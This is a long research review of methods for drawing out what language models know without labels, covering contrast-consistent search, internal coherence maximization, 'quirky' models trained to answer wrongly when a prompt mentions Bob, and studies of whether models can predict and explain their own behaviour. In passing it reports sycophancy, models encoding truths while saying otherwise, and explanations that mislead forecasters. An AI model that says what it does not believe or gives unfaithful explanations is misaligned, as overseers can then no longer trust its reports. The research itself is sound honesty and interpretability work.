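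Cluster normalisation can remove a distraction only if both halves of a pair share it and it divides the data into recognisable groups. It barely changed the gap between the plain, literal and professor prompts. It would probably not remove a feature such as "most people believe this" either. That feature, like truth, has opposite values in the two halves of a pair, so it would largely cancel out of the averages that the method uses to form its groups.

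### Whose beliefs would CCS find?

The hardest possibility to rule out is that the search has found someone else's beliefs instead of the model's own. Representing what a particular person thinks helps a language model predict what that person will write next. Most people's beliefs are reasonably consistent. For example, someone who believes that the Earth is flat will usually deny that it is round. A representation of that person's beliefs can therefore pass the same consistency checks as the model's own beliefs, and adding more checks may not help. The DeepMind team expect this problem to affect future unsupervised methods as well, including any that avoid detecting "Banana" instead of knowledge.

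In an online post about how CCS might help make much more capable models honest, Collin Burns (2022) had anticipated the problem and thought it was solvable. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only something like what a human would say is true, but that a much more capable model would also represent its own beliefs. He expected a model to represent only a few such "truth-like" features consistently, because it might often be useful to represent whether a claim is true and whether a human would accept it, but seldom whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt mentioned him.

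If there are only a few candidate features, researchers could find them by running CCS repeatedly, each time looking for a feature uncorrelated with those already found. They would then have to work out which one represents the model's own belief. Burns suggested using questions too hard for any human. On such questions, a feature for human opinion should give "Yes" and "No" about equal probability, while a feature for the belief of a more capable model should favour one answer.

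CCS in its original form doesn't seem well suited to this last step. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the confidence loss pushes a probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is, since 0.99 and 0.01 always give a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.4. A CCS probe output near 0 or 1 is therefore poor evidence that the model is confident.

Others doubt that the list would be short. Robert Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, argued that many belief systems besides the model's own would count as truth-like. The DeepMind team make the same point, noting that a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

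Neither side has counted these features. The DeepMind team also looked for an obvious case of CCS recovering the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but mostly got inaccurate probes that disagreed with one another. A model plausibly represents many points of view, but there is little direct evidence that CCS often finds one of them by accident. Nobody has shown, however, that CCS finds the model's own view rather than that of a well-informed person. These two views would agree on nearly every question that researchers can check.

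### Models trained to be wrong about some things

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a more controlled version of the problem by training models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the arithmetic task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. In a geography task, he thinks the largest city in each region is its capital. They used eight base models and 12 tasks, giving 96 "quirky" models.

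They then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. A probe that had learned to predict the model's output would now give Bob's wrong answers, while a probe that had learned to detect the truth would still be right. They measured success as the share of the gap between two reference probes that a method recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

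The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53. The ceiling is the score of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The best method, a probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, scored 0.79 and recovered about three-quarters of the gap. When the questions in Bob's contexts were no harder than those used for training, it recovered 89%. So the models still encoded much of the correct information when their training led them to say something else.

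When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it recovered a respectable 54% of the gap. It also rarely switched to following Bob, and a CCS probe that did well on its training questions usually did well in Bob's contexts too. Probes trained with labels were less predictable, and those trained on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

But researchers would normally want to train an unsupervised method on all their questions, including those they can't answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the data, from both Alice's and Bob's contexts, it did much worse, recovering only 15% of the gap. They conclude that the method gained nothing directly from being unsupervised. CCS may have done worse because the name in the prompt now varied from question to question, so that "Alice" and "Bob" had the same effect as "Banana" and "Shed".

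A test with varied prompts on Mistral 7B fits this explanation. CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when all the prompts had the same format. It recovered nothing when the prompts used ten or more styles, and 52% when each of the varied prompts ended with the same question about whether the statement was correct. The best method trained with labels still recovered 83% with the mixed styles. Variation in the prompts seems to have stopped CCS from finding the truth without removing it from the activations.

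The quirky models are good evidence against the idea that a probe can only recover the view of whichever character the model is playing. They don't completely solve the simulated-character problem, because Alice is always right. A probe that detected what Alice would say, even in Bob's contexts, would get the same score as one that detected the truth. To tell the two probes apart, researchers would need a model that has learned the correct answers to at least some questions that Alice gets wrong.

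In Bob's contexts, the model's correct information doesn't determine its answer, so that information may be knowledge without being a belief. Even an accurate probe may miss the direction that matters for behaviour. Schouten and Bloem distinguish two directions: the one that best separates activations for true and false statements, and the one along which an activation would have to move to get from one half of a contrast pair to the other. Measuring accuracy tests the first, while altering the activations and observing the output tests the second. Mallen and colleagues found that altering activations along the direction between the average true and average false activation changed the models' answers far more than altering them along the direction found by an ordinary probe trained on labels.

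## Can labels chosen to agree with one another draw out what a model knows?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) requires agreement only between the two halves of each contrast pair, so labels chosen by coin toss can satisfy it. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including Collin Burns, who had led the work on CCS, also required answers to different questions to fit together. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a model can predict from one another and that breaks no stated logical rule. ICM is a form of unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing answers or skills out of a model without giving it correct labels.

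ICM uses a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. Most of the models are base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't been trained further as chatbots. Once ICM has labelled a set of claims, the researchers either put the labelled claims into a prompt as examples or fine-tune the model by training it on them. They then test the model on new claims.

### Scoring a set of labels

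To score a set of labels, ICM hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where D is the labelled set, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. This sum, the mutual predictability, is close to 0 when the model can confidently infer each label from the rest. That should happen when the labels all follow one concept that the model recognises.

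Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all "True". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both labelled "True". The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D),

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability and usually starts at 50.

Three well-known trick questions show what this score can and can't distinguish. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. When did it cover half the lake? The table shows four ways to label two answers to each question, with invented probabilities.

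| Claim | Correct | What most people would say | Random | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball costs 5 cents | True | False | True | True |
| The ball costs 10 cents | False | True | False | True |
| The machines take 5 minutes | True | False | False | True |
| The machines take 100 minutes | False | True | True | True |
| Half the lake after 47 days | True | False | False | True |
| Half the lake after 24 days | False | True | False | True |
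| Probability of each label, given the rest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Contradictions, I(D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Score, U(D) | −31.6 | −15.4 | −207.9 | −9.0 |

The correct labels and the popular ones are both free of contradictions, and both follow a concept that a model could recognise. If the model predicts the popular labels slightly better, as it does here, ICM will choose them. On ordinary sums most people are right, so the two sets of labels would be identical, and high accuracy wouldn't show which concept ICM had found.

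In the last column, the all-true labels get the best score despite their contradictions. I(D) is 6 because the formula counts each of the three contradictory pairs in both orders. Wen and colleagues found that the penalty alone left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly. When two labels conflict, it tries every consistent combination for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score. But the rule for maths problems still allows ICM to label every answer "False".

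### Searching for the best labels

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score, so ICM improves one set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds likeliest given the other labels.
3. It repairs any contradictions that this causes.
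4. It keeps the change if the score has gone up. If the score has gone down by Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), and then returns to step 2.

The number T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on. With the published settings, ICM would accept a 5-point loss 61% of the time at the first step but only 6% at the hundredth. Accepting some losses early helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately.

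CCS can't determine which end of its direction means "true". This is less of a problem for ICM, because each claim in the prompt ends with words such as "I think this claim is", and the model already has some understanding of what "True" means there.

### What the labels achieved

Wen and colleagues first tested ICM on three benchmarks. The model had to judge solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and to pick the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (Alpaca). In a fourth task, it had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows percentage accuracy on new examples for Llama 3.1 8B on the maths problems and Llama 3.1 70B on the other tasks.

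| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each is one person's judgement. ICM came within about a point of the correct labels on every task that had them. The researchers thought this was too good to be true, so they removed the answers from the data files and ran the algorithm again. One of the researchers also reproduced the findings on another model with separate code.

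The blog posts are the best test of whether ICM merely finds what people would say. Five human annotators were right about only 60% of the test pairs, so labels that followed human guesses should have scored about the same. ICM's labels scored 80%. At least on this task, the model's labels reflected information that people don't use well.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the ICM labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random. Models given these labels did clearly worse. The errors in the ICM labels therefore seem to fit the model's own idea of the task, as one would expect if the labels reflected something the model already represented.

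ICM did no better than guessing on a task that the researchers designed to be impossible. They paired poems so that only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and declared that one better. "Mentions the sun" is a simple, perfectly consistent rule, but nothing in the prompt suggested it, and the model presumably judged poems by other criteria. ICM can find only concepts that are already salient to the model for the task.

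In the largest test, the researchers trained a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster version of ICM to label which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They used these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores replies, and then trained the chatbot to get high scores from it. They trained a second chatbot with high-quality human labels instead. The two did equally well on average, with the ICM chatbot ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored both chatbots' replies, so the result is only indirect evidence of which replies were accurate.

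In other tasks, "correct" means what people think. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, ran ICM on four base models with 2,024 everyday moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice. The labels matched crowd workers' judgements at least 81% of the time. On a second benchmark, agreement was highest for commonsense morality, at up to 96%, and lowest for comparing how pleasant two outcomes were, at about 60% for two of the smaller models. ICM can evidently recover common opinion when the prompt evokes it. These results can't show whether it would depart from common opinion on a factual question that most people get wrong.

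Alizadeh and colleagues also used claims that various groups of people have certain human rights. ICM labels failed to affirm the right in 4.1% of cases, compared with 12.0% for base models that answered directly. The benchmark counts affirming a right as correct, so labelling every claim "True" would presumably have scored even better. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence of moral understanding.

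### Simpler methods do nearly as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM account for its results. One of them, Fabien Roger, had also helped develop ICM. They took the performance gap between asking the model directly and giving it correct labels, and measured how much of it each method closed.

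The simplest method puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. On GSM8K, four such examples raised accuracy from about 51% to 61%, while correct labels could raise it to about 68%. Across the three main benchmarks, random labels gave 53 to 93% of the improvement that correct labels could give. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of the best result with correct labels. The random labels carried no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it faced and how to answer.

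A second method, bootstrapping, uses the model's answers from one round as the example labels in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues combined it with enforced consistency. In maths, for example, they took the answer to each problem that the model was most confident in, labelled it and any matching answers "True", and labelled the rest "False". Two rounds recovered 83 to 100% of the gap, and fine-tuning with the same method recovered 91 to 99%.

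These results weaken the case that ICM succeeds by searching for the most coherent set of labels. The original paper called mutual predictability the most important part of the algorithm, but bootstrapping never calculates it. Bootstrapping may still increase it indirectly, because the model takes earlier labels into account when choosing each new one. The experiments show that an explicit search is unnecessary on these benchmarks, but they don't show how much coherence contributes.

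Shrivastava and colleagues also found that answers had leaked into the TruthfulQA experiment. The consistency rule required two answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their correct labels matched. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all of them wrong. The rule reveals that these four are either all true or all false. If the model is sure that one is false, the algorithm can label the other three correctly even if the model knows nothing about them. The leak probably doesn't explain most of ICM's success, because Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately without the rule.

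The original comparison may also have made ICM's gains look too large. Its prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models tend to predict numbers instead of words. Shrivastava's team asked directly about the blog posts with a somewhat different prompt, and the model was right about 75% of the time, up from about 65% in the original study. The model could already outperform people at the task, and correct labels raised its accuracy only to 78%, so there was little left for any method to draw out.

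Increasing the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by around 10 points when the labels were correct, but the simple methods mostly gained nothing, and some dropped to 50 to 55%. Nobody has tested ICM itself at that size. The gap may be weak evidence of what the models knew to begin with, since 30,000 correct labels probably teach a model something new.

The team couldn't reproduce two of ICM's main results, even with the official code and settings that the original researchers had confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers told the team they had had similar trouble. Users can't simply stop the algorithm at the peak, because finding the peak requires the correct answers. However, a replication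 by one of ICM's developers succeeded, and the results on moral claims also count in ICM's favour, so the algorithm seems to work for some researchers but to be fragile.

The method is also slow. At each step, the model must process every claim labelled so far, so labelling n claims takes at least n²/2 passes, or about 33,000 for 256 claims. By comparison, bootstrapping needs a number of passes proportional to n.

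### Three stress tests

The benchmarks had made the task easy because truth was the most salient feature, true and false claims were about equally common, and every claim had a definite answer. Canavan and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time.

They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which would have taken too much compute. They also tested direct questions, prompts with random labels, CCS, the top principal component, and a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers in the hope that it would also work on harder claims. None of the methods involved fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

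In the first test, the model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem. In the prompt, a professor was also credited with one of the two answers, chosen at random. This cue to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with others instead of giving the right answer, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The pattern fits the idea that these methods pick up whatever stands out most. Cluster normalisation, which had reduced the effect of random words on CCS, did not appreciably change the effect of mentioning the professor.

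The same test used LIAR, a set of political statements from a fact-checking website. Each statement is labeled as accurate or inaccurate and as left-wing or right-wing, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method found political leaning when the prompt asked about it, but almost every method still followed leaning more closely than accuracy when the prompt asked about accuracy. A small model may not know whether many of these statements are accurate, in which case the methods could find only leaning. Even so, a researcher without the correct labels would see a consistent set of "True" and "False" labels and have no sign that they tracked political leaning.

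Bootstrapping did slightly better on online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, only bootstrapping mostly followed the prompt. The other methods tracked whether the comment was toxic about as closely as whether it was sexually explicit, or more closely.

The second test used unbalanced training data. It included the maths problems, on which CCS did worse when trained only on correct solutions, and sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. In practice, nearly all available sequences would be safe. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method achieved an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on comparisons of numbers, which didn't use these sequences for training, reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on the 8B model.

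The third test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no factual answer. A good method should give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the politics. Canavan's team measured this as

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

where Var is the variance, and maths and politics count equally in the total. If the scores for both are equally spread out around the same average, the result is 50%. If the political scores all sit at the average of the maths scores, it is 100%. Every method scored below 60%, although some ranked the maths solutions well.

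Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later summarised two kinds of failure in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Some probes had only learned to tell maths from politics, which is partly a fault of the artificial mixture. Bootstrapping ended up labelling all the politically liberal claims as correct. These labels fit together well, and they could reflect the model's opinion or the view of a typical liberal author.

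The researchers tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably. They trained a CCS probe on the hard claims and a labelled set of easy ones at the same time, so that the easy labels would steer it away from irrelevant features. They also combined the predictions of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that truth would be among the features the probes picked up, and weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the majority or by how well it did on the easy set. Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that avoided the political cue on LIAR, but they wrongly tracked toxicity in the online comments.

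Correct labels would not remove all the uncertainty either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, within a formal model of the problem, that even if every evaluation in training is correct, a training method that doesn't favor some robustly capable agents over others isn't guaranteed to produce an honest one.

### When should coherence lead to truth?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like ICM work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as

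log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

If the model's probabilities obey the usual rules, this is the logarithm of the probability of all the answers together.

In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% never use it and are split evenly among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5% each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries, both by 35% to 30%. But mayonnaise with both is the most coherent pair of answers, scoring log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Coherence favours answers that one person is likely to give together over answers that are popular separately, and in this example it selects the answers of a minority.

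ICM's score differs slightly because it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Suppose only 1% of people used mayonnaise on both foods and the other 99% divided evenly as before. The coherence of the mayonnaise pair would drop to −6.64, below the −2.01 of the other pairs. Its mutual predictability would still be a perfect 0, compared with −2 for the mustard and ketchup pairs, because anyone who uses mayonnaise on one food uses it on the other. ICM's score can therefore favour a rare set of answers that strongly predict each other. Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to mostly agree when there are so many questions that further examples hardly change the model's predictions.

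The theory treats coherence as a form of regularisation, which means penalising complicated explanations so that a method doesn't just memorise its examples. A set of answers with a coherence of −20 takes about 20 bits to describe, given the model's expectations. Suppose that we check the answers on N randomly chosen questions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy we measure differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

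√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N],

where L is the length of the description in bits. With 1,000 checked questions and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.15 for a 20-bit description and 0.45 for a 200-bit one. The more coherent the answers, the more we can trust the check.

ICM has no checked questions, though. Qiu's team conjecture that the model's pretraining text plays this role. They prove that using the model that most closely approximates the source of the data to measure coherence gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. They caution that this doesn't make coherence the best form of regularisation in practice, and they haven't compared it with others. In the theorem, "accuracy" means agreement with the source of the data, which for a language model is largely human writing that contains misconceptions as well as facts.

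The theory predicts success only if the true answers are more coherent, as measured by the model, than the average set of answers the model would produce. Otherwise the search may return answers that are coherent but false. This condition looks more like a minimum requirement than a guarantee. In the trick-question example, the correct labels score far better than random ones but worse than the popular ones.

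Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that coherence would favour a well-constructed conspiracy theory. They reply that such a theory would conflict with most of what the model has learned, and that people have often recognised false ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, by noticing that they conflict with other principles. This reply is convincing for beliefs that contradict a lot of other text, but less so for a popular mistake that contradicts little else. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their simple methods may fail in that case, where a false human belief is both consistent and salient.

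Some preliminary experiments support the theory. GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones, and a very small model scored them. The small model gave higher probabilities to the wrong solutions when it scored each one alone, but the honest solutions did better when it measured how well solutions to related problems predicted each other. In another experiment, repeatedly revising answers to make them more coherent raised a small model's accuracy on 100 maths problems from 24.9% to 35.6%. The average run had peaked at 45.9%, so further revision often made the answers worse.

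The last experiment shows that coherence can also select for a shared style. The team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and had it revise each answer in light of the others more than 2,000 times. They chose a set-up in which the effect was especially clear. The emotional answers kept their style and the scientific ones gradually adopted it, until an explanation of photosynthesis included the phrase "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The sixteen answers came to sound like one person, but the team measured only their style, not their correctness.

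## Does a model predict its own behaviour better than another model can?

Self-prediction tests whether a model can correctly predict the response it gives in a separate conversation. If models could predict their own behaviour well, researchers might be able to learn about the models' beliefs and goals by asking them.

A correct forecast is weak evidence of self-knowledge, however, because an outsider may be able to make it too. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that correctly reports that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6. Any other model that can multiply would forecast the same answer. A forecaster can even do well without reading the prompt. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, someone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time.

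Binder and colleagues compared each model's self-predictions with cross-predictions, which are predictions by a second model trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model does better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that the second model lacks despite that training.

### Forecasting the second character of an answer

Suppose a researcher asks Llama 3.1 70B to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", and it would answer "Fuji". The second character of its answer is "u". With Llama as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, the experiment has five steps:

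1. Binder and colleagues give Llama many prompts of this kind and record its answers with random sampling turned off.
2. They turn each prompt into a hypothetical question: if you were asked to complete this phrase, what would be the second character of your response? For this prompt, the correct reply is "u".
3. They fine-tune Llama on about 30,000 hypothetical questions with the correct replies.
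4. They fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, again with replies that are correct for Llama.
5. They test both models on new kinds of prompt. For example, the training data includes Wikipedia sentences and lists of countries, while the test includes sentences from stories and lists of animals.

Both models have to reply without writing out any reasoning. The questions are about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and just complete the phrase. Other properties include the first word, whether a number is even, and whether the model picked the option that would make more money.

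Fine-tuning slightly changes Llama's answers to ordinary prompts. Binder and colleagues used the fine-tuned Llama's answers both to train GPT-4o and to score the final test, which should have given GPT-4o a small advantage.

### The self-prediction advantage

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. When GPT-4o was the target, it predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted it with 36.6%, so GPT-4o was not simply worse at the task. GPT-3.5, the weakest model tested, predicted itself only 0.8 percentage points more accurately than other models predicted it.

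Even the trained models were wrong about half the time, and they had shown little of this ability before training. GPT-4o's accuracy before training was 32.6%, roughly what it would have scored by always guessing the most common reply. Some of its improvement may only reflect answering more often, since untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction.

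GPT-4o might have needed more examples to learn how Llama behaves, so Binder and colleagues varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. When it predicted GPT-4 instead, its accuracy levelled off at 36.2% after 20,000 examples, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy. More examples of the same kind would probably not have closed either gap.

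The self-trained models also predicted more accurately how often they would give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. It should then forecast that the second character will be "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30% of the time. The training examples contained only the most probable answer to each prompt, so they didn't directly teach these proportions. For the second character of Llama's animal names, the average gap between forecast and actual probabilities was 23.0 points before training, 21.3 with cross-prediction and 8.7 with self-prediction. But Llama showed no clear advantage of this kind on questions about its ethical choices or which multiple-choice options it would pick.

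In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary prompts, without any hypothetical questions, then tested it on prompts where its own answers had changed. Its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it hadn't just memorised its old behaviour. The result held after they adjusted for any increase in how predictable the answers had become. They didn't compare it with a second model, though, so we don't know whether one that saw the same 1,000 answers could have forecast the change equally well.

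### Where self-prediction fails

When models had to predict something about a long response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They couldn't predict whether their review of a film would be positive, what they would call the main character of a story, or how many words they would write. GPT-4o couldn't reliably predict the third word of its answer.

Some forecasts were accurate but gave no sign of privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", a test of sycophancy. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

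The training also transferred poorly to other tests of self-knowledge. On a broad benchmark of models' knowledge about themselves and their situation, GPT-4o scored 0.47 before training and 0.48 after it. A comparison model trained on similar tasks without self-prediction scored 0.49. GPT-4o's one clear gain, from 0.26 to 0.41, was in predicting its own next tokens, which is almost what it had been trained to do. The training did not clearly improve its ability to coordinate with copies of itself.

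### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by self-simulation. When asked for the second character of the answer it would give, the model might first compute that answer, "Fuji", in its earlier layers and then extract the "u" in later ones, all before producing any text.

The experiments did not test for these steps inside the models, but self-simulation would explain much of the pattern. A model could work out one or two words in advance but not a whole film review. If it simulated the probabilities of several answers, its forecasts would be well calibrated. Its forecasts would also change with its behaviour, because both would come from the same computation. Forecasting a reply to "Are you sure?" would be harder, because the model would have to simulate its first answer, the user's challenge and its second answer.

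Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation would count as privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt. But they point out that the model would only have to compute an answer in the ordinary way and extract a property from it, without representing anything about its own internal states.

If this is right, self-prediction is much like answering a reworded question, because the model computes the same answer as it would for the original prompt, with one added step. A correct prediction then shows that the model's answer stays the same when the question is framed differently. It doesn't show that the model has a standing belief about its own behaviour, which we would expect to also guide its answers to other questions about itself.

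### Is a model just its own closest relative?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself better than another model can merely because the other model is less similar to it. If each model predicts from a general sense of what models like it tend to say, Llama will predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o will. Training GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behaviour would reduce the difference but might not remove it. On this view, a fair comparison would use a model nearly identical to Llama, which might predict Llama just as well as Llama does.

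To test this, Song and colleagues used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. Some were near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The tests involved pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". For each pair, the researchers measured the model's preference directly:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence).

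The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They calculated how well each model's stated judgements correlated with its own preferences and with those of every other model. None of the models had been trained to predict its own behaviour.

The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method, but their judgements and preferences were only loosely related, with correlations of at most 0.25 even within the same model. A model's own judgements didn't match its preferences significantly better than its close relatives' judgements did. Only the judgements of unrelated models did significantly worse, by about 0.03. Models also showed no advantage in predicting themselves in a second experiment, where they chose the better of two words to continue a text.

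Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's judgements matched its own preferences better than its similarity to other models would predict. They found no such boost, but this test is less decisive than it seems. Suppose model A's judgements consist of its own preferences plus unrelated noise. Then

correlation(A's judgements, B's preferences) = r × similarity(A, B),

where r is the correlation between A's judgements and its own preferences, and the similarity is the correlation between the two models' preferences. A model's similarity to itself is 1, so its result lies on the same straight line as the results for all the other models. There would be no extra boost even if A reported its own preferences perfectly.

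The comparison with close relatives is better evidence. Models from the same family had measurably different preferences, so a model with access to its own preferences should have matched itself better than it matched its relatives. But the difference could have been too small to detect. If r were 0.2 and the similarity between two models were 0.8, the correlation would be 0.20 for a model with itself and 0.16 with its relative.

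These results don't contradict the original experiment either, since Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction before training. Self-simulation wouldn't obviously help with the grammar test, because a model doesn't normally compute the probability of a whole sentence and give it as an answer. The lack of an advantage in choosing the next word is more troubling, because these models work by predicting words.

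In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a pattern closer to what we would expect if the similarity objection were right. They fine-tuned several models to describe what features inside Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on one measure, slightly below the earlier Llama 3 8B (77.0) and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B (77.1). Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model, scored 70.3.

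### Explanations that help others forecast

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations of their decisions helped others to predict them. In one task, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then forecasts what the first would decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It makes this forecast once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation provided:

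gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would provide a third of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations provided between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had made the same decision. The models' own explanations gave larger gains in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. This effect is small because the gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement in accuracy. With a starting accuracy of 70%, an advantage of 3 points would mean less than one extra correct forecast in a hundred.

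Some of the advantage may come from the written reasoning that most of these models produce before they answer, which the outside explainers couldn't see. The Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five. Similarity could also explain the advantage, because every outside explainer came from a different family than the model it was explaining.

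The explanations were sometimes badly misleading. GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, on the principle that it shouldn't actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. About 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every forecaster to the wrong prediction.

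### Self-prediction without special training

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found signs of a self-advantage without fine-tuning any models to predict themselves. It used four tasks: predicting a particular word of an answer, predicting a decision about a moral dilemma, recognising which of several similar prompts had produced a text, and guessing a secret word from clues written by the same model. On average, models did better on their own behaviour or clues than other models did (p = 0.021).

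But the other models had not trained on examples of the target's behaviour, so they weren't as well informed about it as the target. Naphade and colleagues also compared each model with an average of the others and did not control for similarity between models, so a model similar to the target might have predicted its behaviour just as well as the target did.

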